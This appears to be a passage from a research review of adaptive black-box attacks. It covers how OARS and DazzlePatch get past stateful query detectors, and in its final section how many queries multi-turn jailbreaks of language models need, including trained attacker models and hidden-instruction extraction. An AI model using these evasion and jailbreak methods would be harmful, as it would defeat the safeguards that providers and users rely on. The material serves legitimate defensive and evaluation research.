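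| Spacing σ | Average change per colour value (0–255 scale) | Collisions in successful CIFAR-10 attacks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 91.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 95.6% | 82.2% | 73.0% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.4% | 6.4% | 28.0% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.6% | 6.8% | 50.0% |

A rough calculation explains the sudden drop on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.001, a query shares about 46 of its 50 hashes with the image it started from, well above Blacklight's threshold of 25. At σ = 0.01, about 4% of the colour values cross into another bin, so about 44% of the runs of 20 values stay the same. The query then shares about 22 hashes, just below the threshold. At σ = 0.05, it shares almost none.

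Very wide spacing weakens the attack because NES assumes that the score changes at a steady rate between x and each query, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the distance grows. On ImageNet, σ = 0.05 left accuracy at 50%, while σ = 0.005 reduced it to 23%. The attacker therefore wants the narrowest spacing that avoids collisions, which varies by detector and dataset.

These results seem to contradict a test by Blacklight's designers, in which adding noise of 0.01 to every query cut the success rate of NES to 0%. Their attacks were targeted, which is harder, but the main reason is probably that they added the noise on top of the attack's own spacing (σ) of 0.001, and the attack made no allowance for it. The noise would have affected the difference between two scores about seven times as much as the direction that NES was trying to measure. Feng and colleagues instead increased σ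 itself, and because the attacker knows u exactly, the larger change is part of the measurement.

### Measuring the threshold from rejections

The first version of the adaptive attack, NESRadial, finds the right spacing by binary search between 0.001 and 0.5. The attacker sends 20 noisy copies of the image at one spacing and counts the rejections. If the service rejects 10% or more, the spacing is too narrow and the attacker tries a wider one. Otherwise the attacker tries a narrower one.

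Suppose a detector rejects most queries at a spacing below 0.02 and very few above 0.03. The search might begin like this:

| Step | Spacing tested | Queries rejected out of 20 | The best spacing lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2505 | 0 | 0.001 and 0.2505 |
| 2 | 0.1258 | 0 | 0.001 and 0.1258 |
| 3 | 0.0634 | 0 | 0.001 and 0.0634 |
| 4 | 0.0322 | 1 | 0.001 and 0.0322 |
| 5 | 0.0166 | 14 | 0.0166 and 0.0322 |
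| 6 | 0.0244 | 4 | 0.0244 and 0.0322 |

After ten steps and 200 queries, the attacker has located the best spacing to within 0.0005.

Label-only attacks use the same kind of search to find the boundary between two image categories. A similarity detector is also a classifier, which labels queries "allowed" or "rejected", so a service that tells users when it rejects a query gives them label-only access to the detector. Blacklight's secret salt doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to calculate a hash.

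The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. Feng and colleagues chose search ranges for each dataset and used the same ranges against every detector. They chose them by running trial attacks on one or two images, which took about 1,000 queries and less than 15 minutes per dataset.

### Redrawing the queries that collide

Even when queries are well spaced, some collide by chance. OARS replaces each of these with a new random query. This does little harm to NES, because it averages over random directions and doesn't need any particular one.

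If a share c of the queries collides, and collisions are independent, the attacker needs 1/(1 − c) queries on average to get a usable answer, and the chance that k tries all collide is cᵏ. With c at 10%, an answer takes 1.1 queries on average. Feng and colleagues allowed NES five tries per direction, and at that rate all five would collide only once in 100,000 cases. At the original spacing, where 95.6% of queries collided, an answer would take about 23 queries on average, and all five tries would collide 80% of the time. Redrawing is therefore practical only after the attacker has tuned the spacing.

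### Longer steps and coarser boundary searches

NES also sends a query each time it moves the image along the estimated gradient. With the step size of 0.01 used in the first tests, each colour value changes by about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the detector can match the new image to the previous one and reject it. NESRadial doubles the step size after several rejections in a row and halves it when there are none.

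In the final settings for CIFAR-10, the step is always 0.1, twice the usual perturbation bound. Clipping then keeps the image within the bound by putting every colour value at one edge of its allowed range. If the next gradient estimate reverses a value's sign, the value jumps to the opposite edge, a change of about 25 on the colour scale. About half of these jumps cross into another bin. By the same rough calculation as before, reversing just 10% of the signs leaves about 18 matching hashes, too few for a collision.

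Label-only attacks have a further difficulty because their binary search for the decision boundary sends increasingly similar pictures. If the two starting pictures differ by 60 per colour value on average, the fifth query differs from the nearest earlier one by about 2, and the sixth by about 1. On CIFAR-10, a difference of 1 leaves about 33 matching hashes, so the sixth query collides. This agrees with the Blacklight paper's tests, in which HopSkipJump triggered its first detection after six queries. An attacker can stop the search at the first rejection and keep the last misclassified image, but then knows the boundary's position less precisely.

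BoundaryRadial, the adapted Boundary Attack, treats a rejected sideways move as if the image had stayed misclassified. The ordinary attack lengthens its moves when too many leave the image misclassified, so rejections make the adapted version spread its queries further apart. If the service rejects every step towards the original picture, the attack skips that stage and continues from the best sideways move.

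Square Attack needs a different change, because altering one small square leaves most of the picture, and so most of its hashes, unchanged. Ali, Azad and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the OARS version draws several squares instead of one and looks for those that cause the least detection. Feng and colleagues allowed it up to 300 tries per step on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

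### Results against four detectors

In the final tests, Feng and colleagues used NES, Square Attack, HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack, SurFree and QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller space. They ran these attacks against the 2019 detector, Blacklight, PIHA (which hashes the hues of a blurred picture) and a detector designed for malware on industrial devices. They used 100 samples and a limit of 100,000 queries.

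Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, OARS raised the success rate of NES from 0% to 99%, with about 1,540 queries per attack. On ImageNet, NES reached 100% with about 10,551 queries. The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 test on 1,000 images to check that the result was not due to the small original sample. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0%.

| Attack with OARS | Attack success rate | Queries |
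|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 2,819 |
| QEBA | 97% | 1,324 |
| NES | 96% | 1,585 |
| Square Attack | 93% | 206 |
| HopSkipJump | 86% | 1,573 |
| SurFree | 83% | 149 |

The 0% success rate for unmodified NES is lower than in the first version of the work, where NES at the original spacing fooled the classifier on about a tenth of the images. The two sets of tests probably handled rejected queries differently.

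OARS had much lower success rates in some ImageNet tests, including 38% and 50%. The number of extra queries generally rose with image size and the number of categories, and it also depended on the detector. These queries cost between less than $1 and about $18, which would deter few attackers.

Other researchers have confirmed the main result. In *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a newer detector, all six OARS attacks got past both Blacklight and PIHA, with success rates from 37% to 100%. Blacklight did worse on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, while PIHA was vulnerable on both. Li and colleagues reported an average success rate of 4.08% against their own detector, about 20 times lower than against Blacklight and PIHA, which puts the average for those two at about 83%.

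OARS attacks are still easy to notice. Against a stricter version of Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NESRadial sent about 900 queries per successful attack, and the defense rejected about 290 of them. Blacklight imposes no penalty beyond rejection, so the attacker could continue. If a service counted each rejection as a flag and banned an account at its tenth flag, the same attack would use up 29 accounts, compared with the 11 that stealthy RayS needs against an ordinary content filter with the same rule. But at a false positive rate of 0.9%, an honest user would also lose an account after about 1,100 uploads.

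### Stricter thresholds and different hashes

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to repair the detectors. In the first version of their paper, they made Blacklight stricter, so that about 15 matching hashes out of 50 counted as a collision instead of more than 25. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against NES with σ = 0.01 from 6.4% to 76.8%. But that σ gave a query spacing suited to the old threshold, and NESRadial soon found one that suited the new threshold.

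They also replaced Blacklight's hashes with ones computed by a neural network trained to recognise altered copies of a picture. The table compares NES at the best of three fixed spacings with the two adaptive attacks. The adaptive columns count an image as correctly classified only if both the ordinary attack and its adaptive version failed on it.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack | NES, fixed spacing | NESRadial | BoundaryRadial |
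|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 66.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural hashes, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 56.8% | 11% | 12.4% |
| Stricter Blacklight, ImageNet | 78.1% | 31.0% | 8% | 30.0% |
| Neural hashes, ImageNet | 77.7% | 67.0% | 44% | 55.0% |

Neural hashes on ImageNet held up best, with more than half the original accuracy left after NESRadial. Against NESRadial on CIFAR-10, three standard image-similarity hashes did worse than the neural hashes, leaving accuracy between 4.4% and 5.6%. At any threshold low enough to avoid frequent false alarms, they missed most queries that were spaced far apart.

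In the final version, a stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and OARS still succeeded on more than 63% of images. A service can't keep tightening the threshold, because false alarms also grow with the store. Feng and colleagues express this as

accuracy = (1 − p)ᴺ × A

where A is the classifier's accuracy without the detector, N is the number of stored queries and p is the chance that two unrelated pictures collide, about one in 250 million at Blacklight's usual threshold. Facebook users were uploading about 300 million photos a day in 2012. With that many in the store and the same p, the detector would let through only about 30% of harmless queries. At the stricter threshold, it would let through less than 1%.

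OARS exploits the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues measured. Each time the defender tightens the threshold, the attacker can space queries further apart, until the gradient estimates become too inaccurate to use.

### Two detectors at once

Combining detectors should make evasion harder, because a query has to get past all of them. Feng and colleagues ran Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10. Success rates with OARS ranged from 63% for SurFree to 95% for Square Attack. Compared with the 1,000-image test against Blacklight alone, HopSkipJump's performance dropped most, with its success rate falling from 86% to 67% and its queries doubling to 3,159. The success rate of NES fell from 96% to 81%, with almost no change in the number of queries.

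The attack uses the same method against two detectors as against one. The attacker doesn't learn which detector rejected a query, and widens the spacing between queries until both detectors let most of them through. A second detector helps only if it forces the attacker to use much wider spacing than the first.

### Hiding the rejections

OARS depends on seeing rejections, so a service could return a random answer instead, making a collision look like an ordinary reply. Feng and colleagues also considered this defense. Blacklight's designers had already rejected the related idea of returning deliberately misleading answers, because it would take more computation and record-keeping.

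Random answers make the attacker's measurement harder, but they don't prevent it. An attacker could take a picture that the classifier recognises easily and send 20 slightly altered copies. Genuine answers would nearly all agree, while random labels would be spread over the available categories, so the attacker could tell when most of the copies had collided. The attacker could then use how much the answers vary to guide each step of the search for the right spacing. Random answers also make false alarms worse for honest users, who would receive a wrong label without knowing it, whereas after a rejection they know to try again.

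*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* had suggested hiding when an attack is detected by banning the account only after a random number of further queries. This delay works against an attacker who changes the spacing many times on one account. An attacker with several accounts could test a different spacing on each and see which accounts get banned.

### Too few accounts to matter

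OARS is hardly necessary against the 2019 detector, since unmodified Square Attack and SurFree need only two or three accounts. Even NES needs few accounts when its queries are spaced more widely. In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues attacked the detector using NES with σ = 0.01. Successful attacks took about 200 queries on average, and 1.6% of those queries triggered a detection, or about three bans per attack. At σ = 0.05, there were about 20 bans per attack. The detector's original tests recorded hundreds or thousands of detections per attack, but those attacks were targeted, which is harder.

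A defender could set the detector to act after fewer than 50 queries, but it would then raise many more false alarms. Feng and colleagues accept that account limits would matter more if a detector needed fewer queries without raising more false alarms.

### Why earlier tests missed the weakness

Feng and colleagues say that earlier evaluations either stopped an attack at its first collision or tested only query blinding, in which the attacker disguises each query, for example by rotating the image. This is not entirely fair to *Blacklight*, whose designers let attackers continue after rejections for up to 100,000 queries without any succeeding. But those attacks were unmodified, so they kept sending the same kind of query that Blacklight had just rejected.

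In separate tests, Blacklight's designers modified the attacks by shifting and rotating the pictures, adding noise, and increasing the learning rate of NES more than a thousandfold. Some of these attacks worked very well. With small random shifts, NES succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The designers still counted this as a success for the defense because Blacklight had detected every attack before it finished. They counted an attack as detected if at least one of its queries was flagged. The results therefore show that the service would have noticed the attacks, but not that rejecting the flagged queries would have stopped them.

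None of the modified attacks used rejections to choose its settings. The designers tried several fixed amounts of noise and several learning rates, but each attack kept its setting throughout, even if the defense rejected nearly all of its queries. Even the attacker that knew every setting except the salt calculated its changes instead of learning from rejections. OARS needs much less information because the attacker can find a suitable spacing by trial and error.

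Query blinding has the same limitation, because the attacker chooses the alterations in advance and applies them at random, without learning from the defense's response. When Li and colleagues later tested Blacklight and PIHA, both detectors held up well against query blinding, except for blinded versions of the Boundary Attack, but did badly against OARS. An evaluation that included only query blinding would have made both detectors look much safer than they were.

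*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues more generally that every stateful defense has to balance robustness against accuracy for ordinary users, and that researchers can measure that balance reliably only with an attacker who adapts properly. OARS has since become a standard test for new detectors. Several designers report that few or no OARS attacks succeed against their detectors, though Ali and colleagues have defeated three of these detectors by other means.

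## Redesigned detectors and their 2026 evaluation

OARS gets past similarity thresholds by spacing its queries further apart, so designers have since looked for signs of an attack that wider spacing doesn't hide. Three new detectors reduced the success rate of OARS to zero or a few percent in their designers' own tests. In June 2026, Ali and colleagues published the results of attacking all three.

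### Linking queries into a graph

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluates a whole series of queries at once. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one in its store and weights the link by the share of hashes they have in common. A query that resembles no stored query stays unlinked, so most harmless queries stand alone or form small, loose groups. An attack grows into a large tree because the attacker sends a batch of noisy copies of one image, moves to a slightly better image and sends another batch.

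The first stage of the check adds up the link weights in each group. Li and colleagues chose the sum over the average because OARS can lower the weight of each link but still has to send many queries. Grubbs's test, a standard test for outliers, then compares the highest score with the others:

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation

Suppose the detector holds 20 groups. Nineteen are harmless and score 0.5 each. The last is an OARS attack of 40 queries, joined by 39 links with a weight of 0.3 each, so it scores 11.7. The scores have a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 2.50, which gives a G of 4.25. This exceeds the critical value of 2.88 for 20 groups at the 1% level, so the attack group is suspicious even though none of its links would have triggered Blacklight.

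In the second stage, a graph neural network (a network that takes a graph as input) classifies each suspicious group by its shape and weights. In a test with HopSkipJump, removing this stage raised the average false positive rate from about zero to 5.29%.

When attacks made up 1% of the traffic, QPA had a false positive rate of 0.04%. It wrongly flagged only 0.23% of the video frames of faces that had caused many false alarms with Blacklight. OARS succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, with rates ranging from zero on ImageNet to 20% with Square Attack on CIFAR-10. Square Attack sometimes succeeds within ten queries, but QPA can't classify a group of queries until the group contains more than 15.

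QPA clears its store every 24 hours, so an attacker can stop at the first rejection and continue the next day. Li and colleagues calculated that an average attack would take 333 days this way, because it needs 6,721 queries and about 20 get through each day. By the same calculation, though, Square Attack on ImageNet would take only 20 days (346 queries at 17.8 a day), and SurFree on CIFAR-10 only four (167 queries at 45.2 a day).

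### Measuring the direction of each change

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a detector that ignores how similar the queries are and measures how they change. For every three consecutive queries, their detector, GWAD, computes

DS = cos θ, where θ is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂

A value of 1 means that the second change continues in the direction of the first, and −1 means that it reverses it.

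Attacks produce characteristic values of the cosine between consecutive changes in the query. When HopSkipJump estimates a gradient, it sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where the u's are random directions of equal length. The changes between these queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the only large term in the dot product of the changes is −u₂ · u₂. The cosine is then −1/(√2 × √2) = −0.5. NES sends its queries in opposite pairs, which gives −1/√2, or about −0.71. Park and colleagues found peaks at both values, while the values for harmless photographs were widely scattered. The length of the u's cancels out of the formula, so an attacker can't remove the peak by spacing the queries further apart.

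GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 values and passes it to a small neural network. In the designers' tests, OARS succeeded against GWAD 0% of the time with NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA, and 5% of the time with Square Attack. GWAD's false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.03% on ImageNet, but 17.99% on consecutive film frames of people's heads.

An attacker can also dilute the pattern by mixing in unrelated pictures. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 harmless queries for each attack query, fell to about 80% with two and was nearly zero with ten. An improved version, GWAD+, first discards queries whose outlines don't resemble those of any of the last 100, which restored detection to over 99%. But this filter is itself a similarity check, so if attackers can make their own queries look unrelated, GWAD+ will discard those too without examining them.

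### A better measure of similarity

*AdvQDet* keeps Blacklight's basic method but replaces the hashes with encodings from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Its designers tuned the encoder to give altered copies of a picture similar encodings. They included some copies with white-box perturbations so that the encoder would also recognise copies that an attacker had deliberately disguised.

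When AdvQDet finds a match, it can return the stored answer to the earlier query instead of rejecting the new one. The attacker then learns nothing new about the classifier, although an attacker who can see scores might notice that two different pictures received identical ones. In the designers' tests, AdvQDet detected attacks after 2.66 queries on average, and no attack succeeded, with or without OARS. The paper gives no false positive rate.

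### Testing whether the scores drift

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, from June 2026, uses the classifier's scores to distinguish attacks from harmless series of similar images. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift during the attack. Stills from a fixed camera may be as similar to each other as an attacker's queries, but their scores should vary without a trend.

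The first phase looks for similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but uses colour bins 80 wide instead of 50. It also shifts the values by a secret amount and rounds some of them up at random, which makes the threshold harder to measure. Once a series has 15 similar queries, the second phase takes the category assigned to the first query and follows its probability through the series. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether successive values are correlated. For neighbouring values only, the test statistic is

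Q = n(n + 2) × r² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of queries and r is the correlation between each score and the next. With n = 15 and r = 0.6, Q is 6.6, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The detector flags anything below 2.5%, so it would flag this series. With r = 0.2, Q is only 0.7 and the series passes.

The detector caught nearly all of the five attacks it was tested on, after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Of the queries it flagged, none were harmless on CIFAR-10 and 6% were on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. The researchers had shuffled the camera stills in this test, which would have removed any natural drift in the scores. But they used consecutive stills in a second test, and the detector flagged none of them.

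The evidence that the new detector stops adaptive attacks is much weaker. The researchers ran OARS only against the first phase, using two attacks and 20 images from each dataset. No attack succeeded, but none succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, although the same two attacks had beaten Blacklight on 86% and 99% of CIFAR-10 images in 2023. Their version of OARS was probably less effective, so its failure against the new detector proves little. They also didn't test an attack designed to hide the drift in the scores.

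### Attacks by outside researchers

Ali and colleagues tested QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet, but not the June 2026 proposal. They first repeated the OARS test with Square Attack on 200 ImageNet photographs. The attack never succeeded against AdvQDet, but against QPA it succeeded on 4% of images, or 7% after five runs. These results matched the designers' claims about OARS, but the detectors had weaknesses that OARS did not exploit.

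All three detectors were vulnerable to restarts, in which an attacker begins again with new random choices each time the detector clears its history. None of the designers had tested this. The evaluations of GWAD and QPA had also relied mostly on the L2 norm.

Changing the norm was enough to evade GWAD. Unmodified Square Attack with an L∞ bound of 0.05 succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD detected only 0.7% of the queries. Most of these images exceeded the L2 limit that GWAD's designers had set, but with an L∞ bound of 0.01, 63.7% of attacks succeeded within that limit. GWAD detects Square Attack better when the attack changes several squares at once, as the OARS version does, which may be why the designers recorded a success rate of only 5%.

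QPA had a similar problem. Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images under an L2 bound and 32.5% under an L∞ bound, even though QPA detected 98% of the queries in the L∞ test. Many of these attacks probably succeeded before QPA had enough queries to judge. Changing 150 squares at a time raised the success rate to 59.5% and cut detection to 17%.

For AdvQDet, Ali and colleagues needed a new attack, which they call DazzlePatch. It takes the central part of the target picture, about half of its area, and pastes it into a different photograph for each query. Square Attack alters only the centre, and the attacker restores the original border at the end. The attack works because the perturbation bound applies only to the final image, so the earlier queries don't have to be near-copies of the original. After the first wrong answer, the attacker keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong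 label so that it still misclassifies the image once the original border is back. Without this step, the success rate against AdvQDet fell from 21% to 13.5%. The borders also have to be real photographs, because AdvQDet detected 99.6% of the queries when the borders were random noise.

The table shows results at the usual L∞ bound of 0.05. Square Attack changed 150 squares at a time against QPA and 170 against AdvQDet.

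| Detector and attack | Success rate, first run | Queries detected, first run | Success rate after restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPA, Square Attack | 59.5% | 17.2% | 67.5% (5 runs) |
| QPA, DazzlePatch | 34.5% | 2.6% | 54.5% (5 runs) |
| AdvQDet, Square Attack | 14.0% | 99.7% | 24.5% (10 runs) |
| AdvQDet, DazzlePatch | 21.0% | 40.6% | 39.0% (10 runs) |

With one run per daily reset, five runs against QPA would take five days, far less than the 333 its designers estimated. Ali and colleagues also continued with larger bounds, up to 0.09. DazzlePatch then reached 87.5% against QPA after 15 runs and 75.5% against AdvQDet after 22, but the changes to the images were nearly twice as large as in AdvQDet's own tests.

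Penalising accounts for detected queries would make these attacks harder to carry out. DazzlePatch sends 700 queries per run, of which AdvQDet detects about 284 and QPA about 18. If an account closed at its tenth detection, one run on one image would take 29 accounts against AdvQDet but only two against QPA. The attack also ignores the answers to detected queries, so the attacker must be able to recognise which queries were detected. It uses the classifier's scores, and Ali and colleagues left a label-only version for later work.

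### Adding random crops

Ali and colleagues then combined AdvQDet with random resized cropping, which takes a random part of each query and enlarges it to full size. Cropping removes some of the borrowed border, so the resulting pictures look more alike and AdvQDet detects more of them.

| L∞ bound and number of runs | AdvQDet alone | AdvQDet with cropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, first run | 21.0% | 11.0% |
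| 0.05, after 10 runs | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.07, after 16 runs | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.09, after 22 runs | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 26.5% in the attack's success rate. This means percentage points, from 75.5% to 49.0%, so the attack lost about a third of its successes. An attacker can recover some of them by using 5,000 queries instead of 700 and a smaller central patch, which raised the success rate on the first run from 11% to 17%. Ali and colleagues give no false positive rate for the combination.

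### The price in false alarms

AdvQDet resisted the outside attacks best, but it raised many false alarms on pictures that look alike. Ali and colleagues counted how often it matched a harmless picture to one from a different category. On German traffic signs, at the threshold its designers had used for that dataset, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 73% of the signs for a speed limit of 80 and 32% of those for 30, but only 0.5% of stop signs. On ImageNet, with 50 pictures per category, the rates ranged from 6% for lemons to 58% for great white sharks. These were categories where the problem was noticeable, so they don't give an average rate for ordinary use. Because AdvQDet returns stored answers, a user who submits one speed-limit sign could receive the label of another.

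None of the three detectors kept its near-zero attack success rate when outsiders attacked it. GWAD and QPA had false positive rates below 0.1% on ordinary photographs, but more than half of the attacks on each succeeded. AdvQDet stopped 79% of first-run attacks at the usual bound, but its false positive rate would be unacceptable for reading traffic signs. Hooda and colleagues described the same trade-off between detection and false alarms for the earlier detectors.

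## How many queries attacks on language models need

Most black-box attacks on image classifiers take hundreds or thousands of queries. Published counts for language models range from about eight calls per successful jailbreak to a few thousand queries. The number depends partly on what the attacker can see and partly on what researchers count as a query.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, looked for the minimum number of queries any attacker would need, given how much each answer reveals.

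### Measuring what an answer reveals

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. With T for the attacker's target and Z for what the attacker sees in one reply,

I(Z;T) = average of log₂ [p(z, t) / (p(z) × p(t))]

If the reply and the target are unrelated, p(z, t) equals p(z) × p(t). The logarithm is then zero, and the reply carries no information about the target.

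Suppose an attacker wants to learn one yes/no fact about a model, such as whether its hidden instructions mention a certain topic. If each reply points to the right answer 89% of the time, the information per reply is

0.89 × log₂(0.445/0.25) + 0.11 × log₂(0.055/0.25) = 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.5 bits

If replies point to the right answer only 56% of the time, each one carries about 0.01 bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin's bound is

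N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

where N is the number of queries and ε is the error the attacker will tolerate. For an error of 0.01, log₂(100) is 6.64. An attacker who gets 0.01 bits per query would then need at least 665 queries, and one who gets 0.5 bits would need at least 14. Greater certainty takes relatively few extra queries. Reducing the error to 0.001 raises the two numbers only to 997 and 20.

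### What logits and reasoning text add

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 4 models and three OLMo 2 models. The attacks tried to jailbreak the model, extract its hidden instructions, or recover text the researchers had made it unlearn. Two attack methods adapted to the model's replies, and a third only reworded the request until it worked. Each attack could send up to 2,000 queries.

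The researchers varied what the attacker could see. Every attacker saw the text of the answer, and some also saw the logits (the model's scores for each possible next word), the reasoning the model writes before answering, or both.

| What the attacker sees | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| Answer text only | 1,000 |
| Answer text and logits | 100 |
| Answer text and reasoning | A few dozen |

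Access to logits cut the number of queries tenfold, close to the eightfold reduction from scores in image attacks. Reasoning text, which has no equivalent in an image classifier, helped even more.

According to the paper's conclusion, showing logits or reasoning adds about 0.5 bits per query and cuts the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The attacks stopped at 2,000 queries, so "thousands" can't mean much more than that. The paper also describes the reduction from showing both signals as roughly tenfold, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

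To check the formula, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries against the information per query on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the information halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03 for the adaptive attacks, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the rewording attack, because that attack ignores the extra information.

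Less random answers also revealed less information. When the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model varies its replies, from 1.0 to 0.3, attacks needed more queries. They call the increase exponential, but under their formula, halving the information only doubles the number of queries.

### Problems with the bound

The formula can't give a strict minimum for yes/no targets. If one reply reveals the answer with certainty, it carries one bit and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives seven. *Spore* (2026), which applies the formula to an attack that extracts private data, notes that a reply can reveal at most one bit about a yes/no target.

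The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps show that the attacker must collect at least the initial uncertainty about the target minus the uncertainty that remains at the end. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the attacker must collect at least log₂(1/ε). That doesn't follow. For a yes/no target, the initial uncertainty is at most one bit. At an error of 0.01, about 0.08 bits remain, so the attacker has to collect only about 0.92 bits.

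The next table compares the two limits with a simple attack that repeats a question and takes the majority answer, assuming the answers are independent.

| Information per query | Published minimum | Corrected minimum | Queries needed for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 665 | 92 | About 385 |
| 0.5 bits | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 bit | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The published formula is therefore more useful as a rough estimate of how many queries are enough. It still gives a valid minimum when the target has more than about 210 possible values, at an error of 0.01. Hidden instructions and unlearned articles easily meet that condition, but jailbreak success, a yes/no outcome, does not. The inverse relation between information and queries holds in both cases.

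The proof also assumes that the target stays fixed while the attacker collects evidence about it. Jailbreaking a model is a different task, because the attacker can usually tell from a reply whether an attempt worked, and the difficulty is finding a request that does. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since two rewordings of a request may get nearly the same refusal, in which case the second reveals very little.

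The proof that an attacker can come close to the number of queries the formula gives assumes that success and failure are equally likely, but most jailbreak attempts on a well-defended model fail. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, even seeing the outcome directly gives only 0.011 bits on average, compared with 0.47 bits if one in ten succeeds. An easily jailbroken model will therefore tend to reveal more information per query and need fewer queries to jailbreak, even if the attacker learns nothing from failures. This may explain some of the measured relation between the two. The comparison between text, logits and reasoning is stronger evidence because it changes what the attacker sees while keeping the model the same.

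### Attacks that need about ten calls

Other researchers report that attackers who see only text need far fewer queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) compares the average number of calls per successful jailbreak, including calls to the language model that writes the attacker's messages. Its own method needed 7.9 calls. Two earlier multi-turn methods, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, needed 9.5 and 11.7, and a method called Tempest reportedly needed 40 to 50.

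These methods probably need so few calls because they start with a strong language model and a set of strategies known to work. A count of ten calls therefore leaves out whatever effort went into finding those strategies. Square Attack's assumptions about images similarly reduced the number of queries it needed.

Some attackers do that work by querying the target. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a language model to find messages that cause particular failures, using the target's replies as feedback. With a few thousand queries, the trained model succeeded at jailbreaking 77% of the time and at causing two kinds of conversational error 45% and 19% of the time. The researchers point out that an attacker needs fewer training queries per goal if the same trained model works for many goals.

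In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that decides when to end a conversation. They trained a separate version against each of GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target | Best method without training on the target | Trained attacker, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 53.5% |
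| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.3% | 38.4% |

With ten conversations per request, the trained attacker reached a success rate of 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each conversation had at most ten turns. These counts exclude the queries the attacker sent during training, when a provider would have a better chance of noticing it than during the short attacks that follow.

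### The several budgets of a multi-turn attack

The budget of an image attack is usually one number, but a multi-turn attack can have separate limits on the turns in a conversation, the retries at each turn, the restarts from the beginning, and the total calls to the target model. The total grows quickly because the other limits multiply. Five turns with three retries each allow 20 calls, and ten such conversations allow 200.

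*MT-JailBench* compares five methods under two sets of limits. In the first, each method used the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 calls. In the second, every method could make at most ten calls in total and three retries per turn, with no restarts. An attack that used all its retries would run out of calls in the third turn.

The benchmark also varied the judge, the program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Each method originally had its own judge, and some judges were much more lenient than others. In the strictest test, a reply counted as a success only if three judges agreed. The table averages the results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models.

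| Method | Own limits, own judge | Ten calls, own judge | Ten calls, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 88.7% | 68.4% | 32.7% |
| FITD | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 16.7% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first. In the strictest test, it did best on three of the four models, while X-Teaming did best on GPT-5, with 25.2% against Crescendo's 18.3%. CoA, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost the most from the ten-call limit because they rely on backtracking or restarting after a failed attempt. FITD hardly needed the extra calls, but it lost more than three quarters of its successes when all three judges had to agree.

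Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o rose by five points under the tighter limits. With 159 requests, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed another ranking by giving both methods the same budget. On Vicuna, a small model from 2023, one method had succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, and another on 32% with one reply. When both could use up to five replies, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The first method also went from five separate lines of search to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

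Limiting the number of messages would do little against these attacks. Crescendo still succeeded on almost half of the requests with ten calls, no more than an ordinary user might make in one conversation.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

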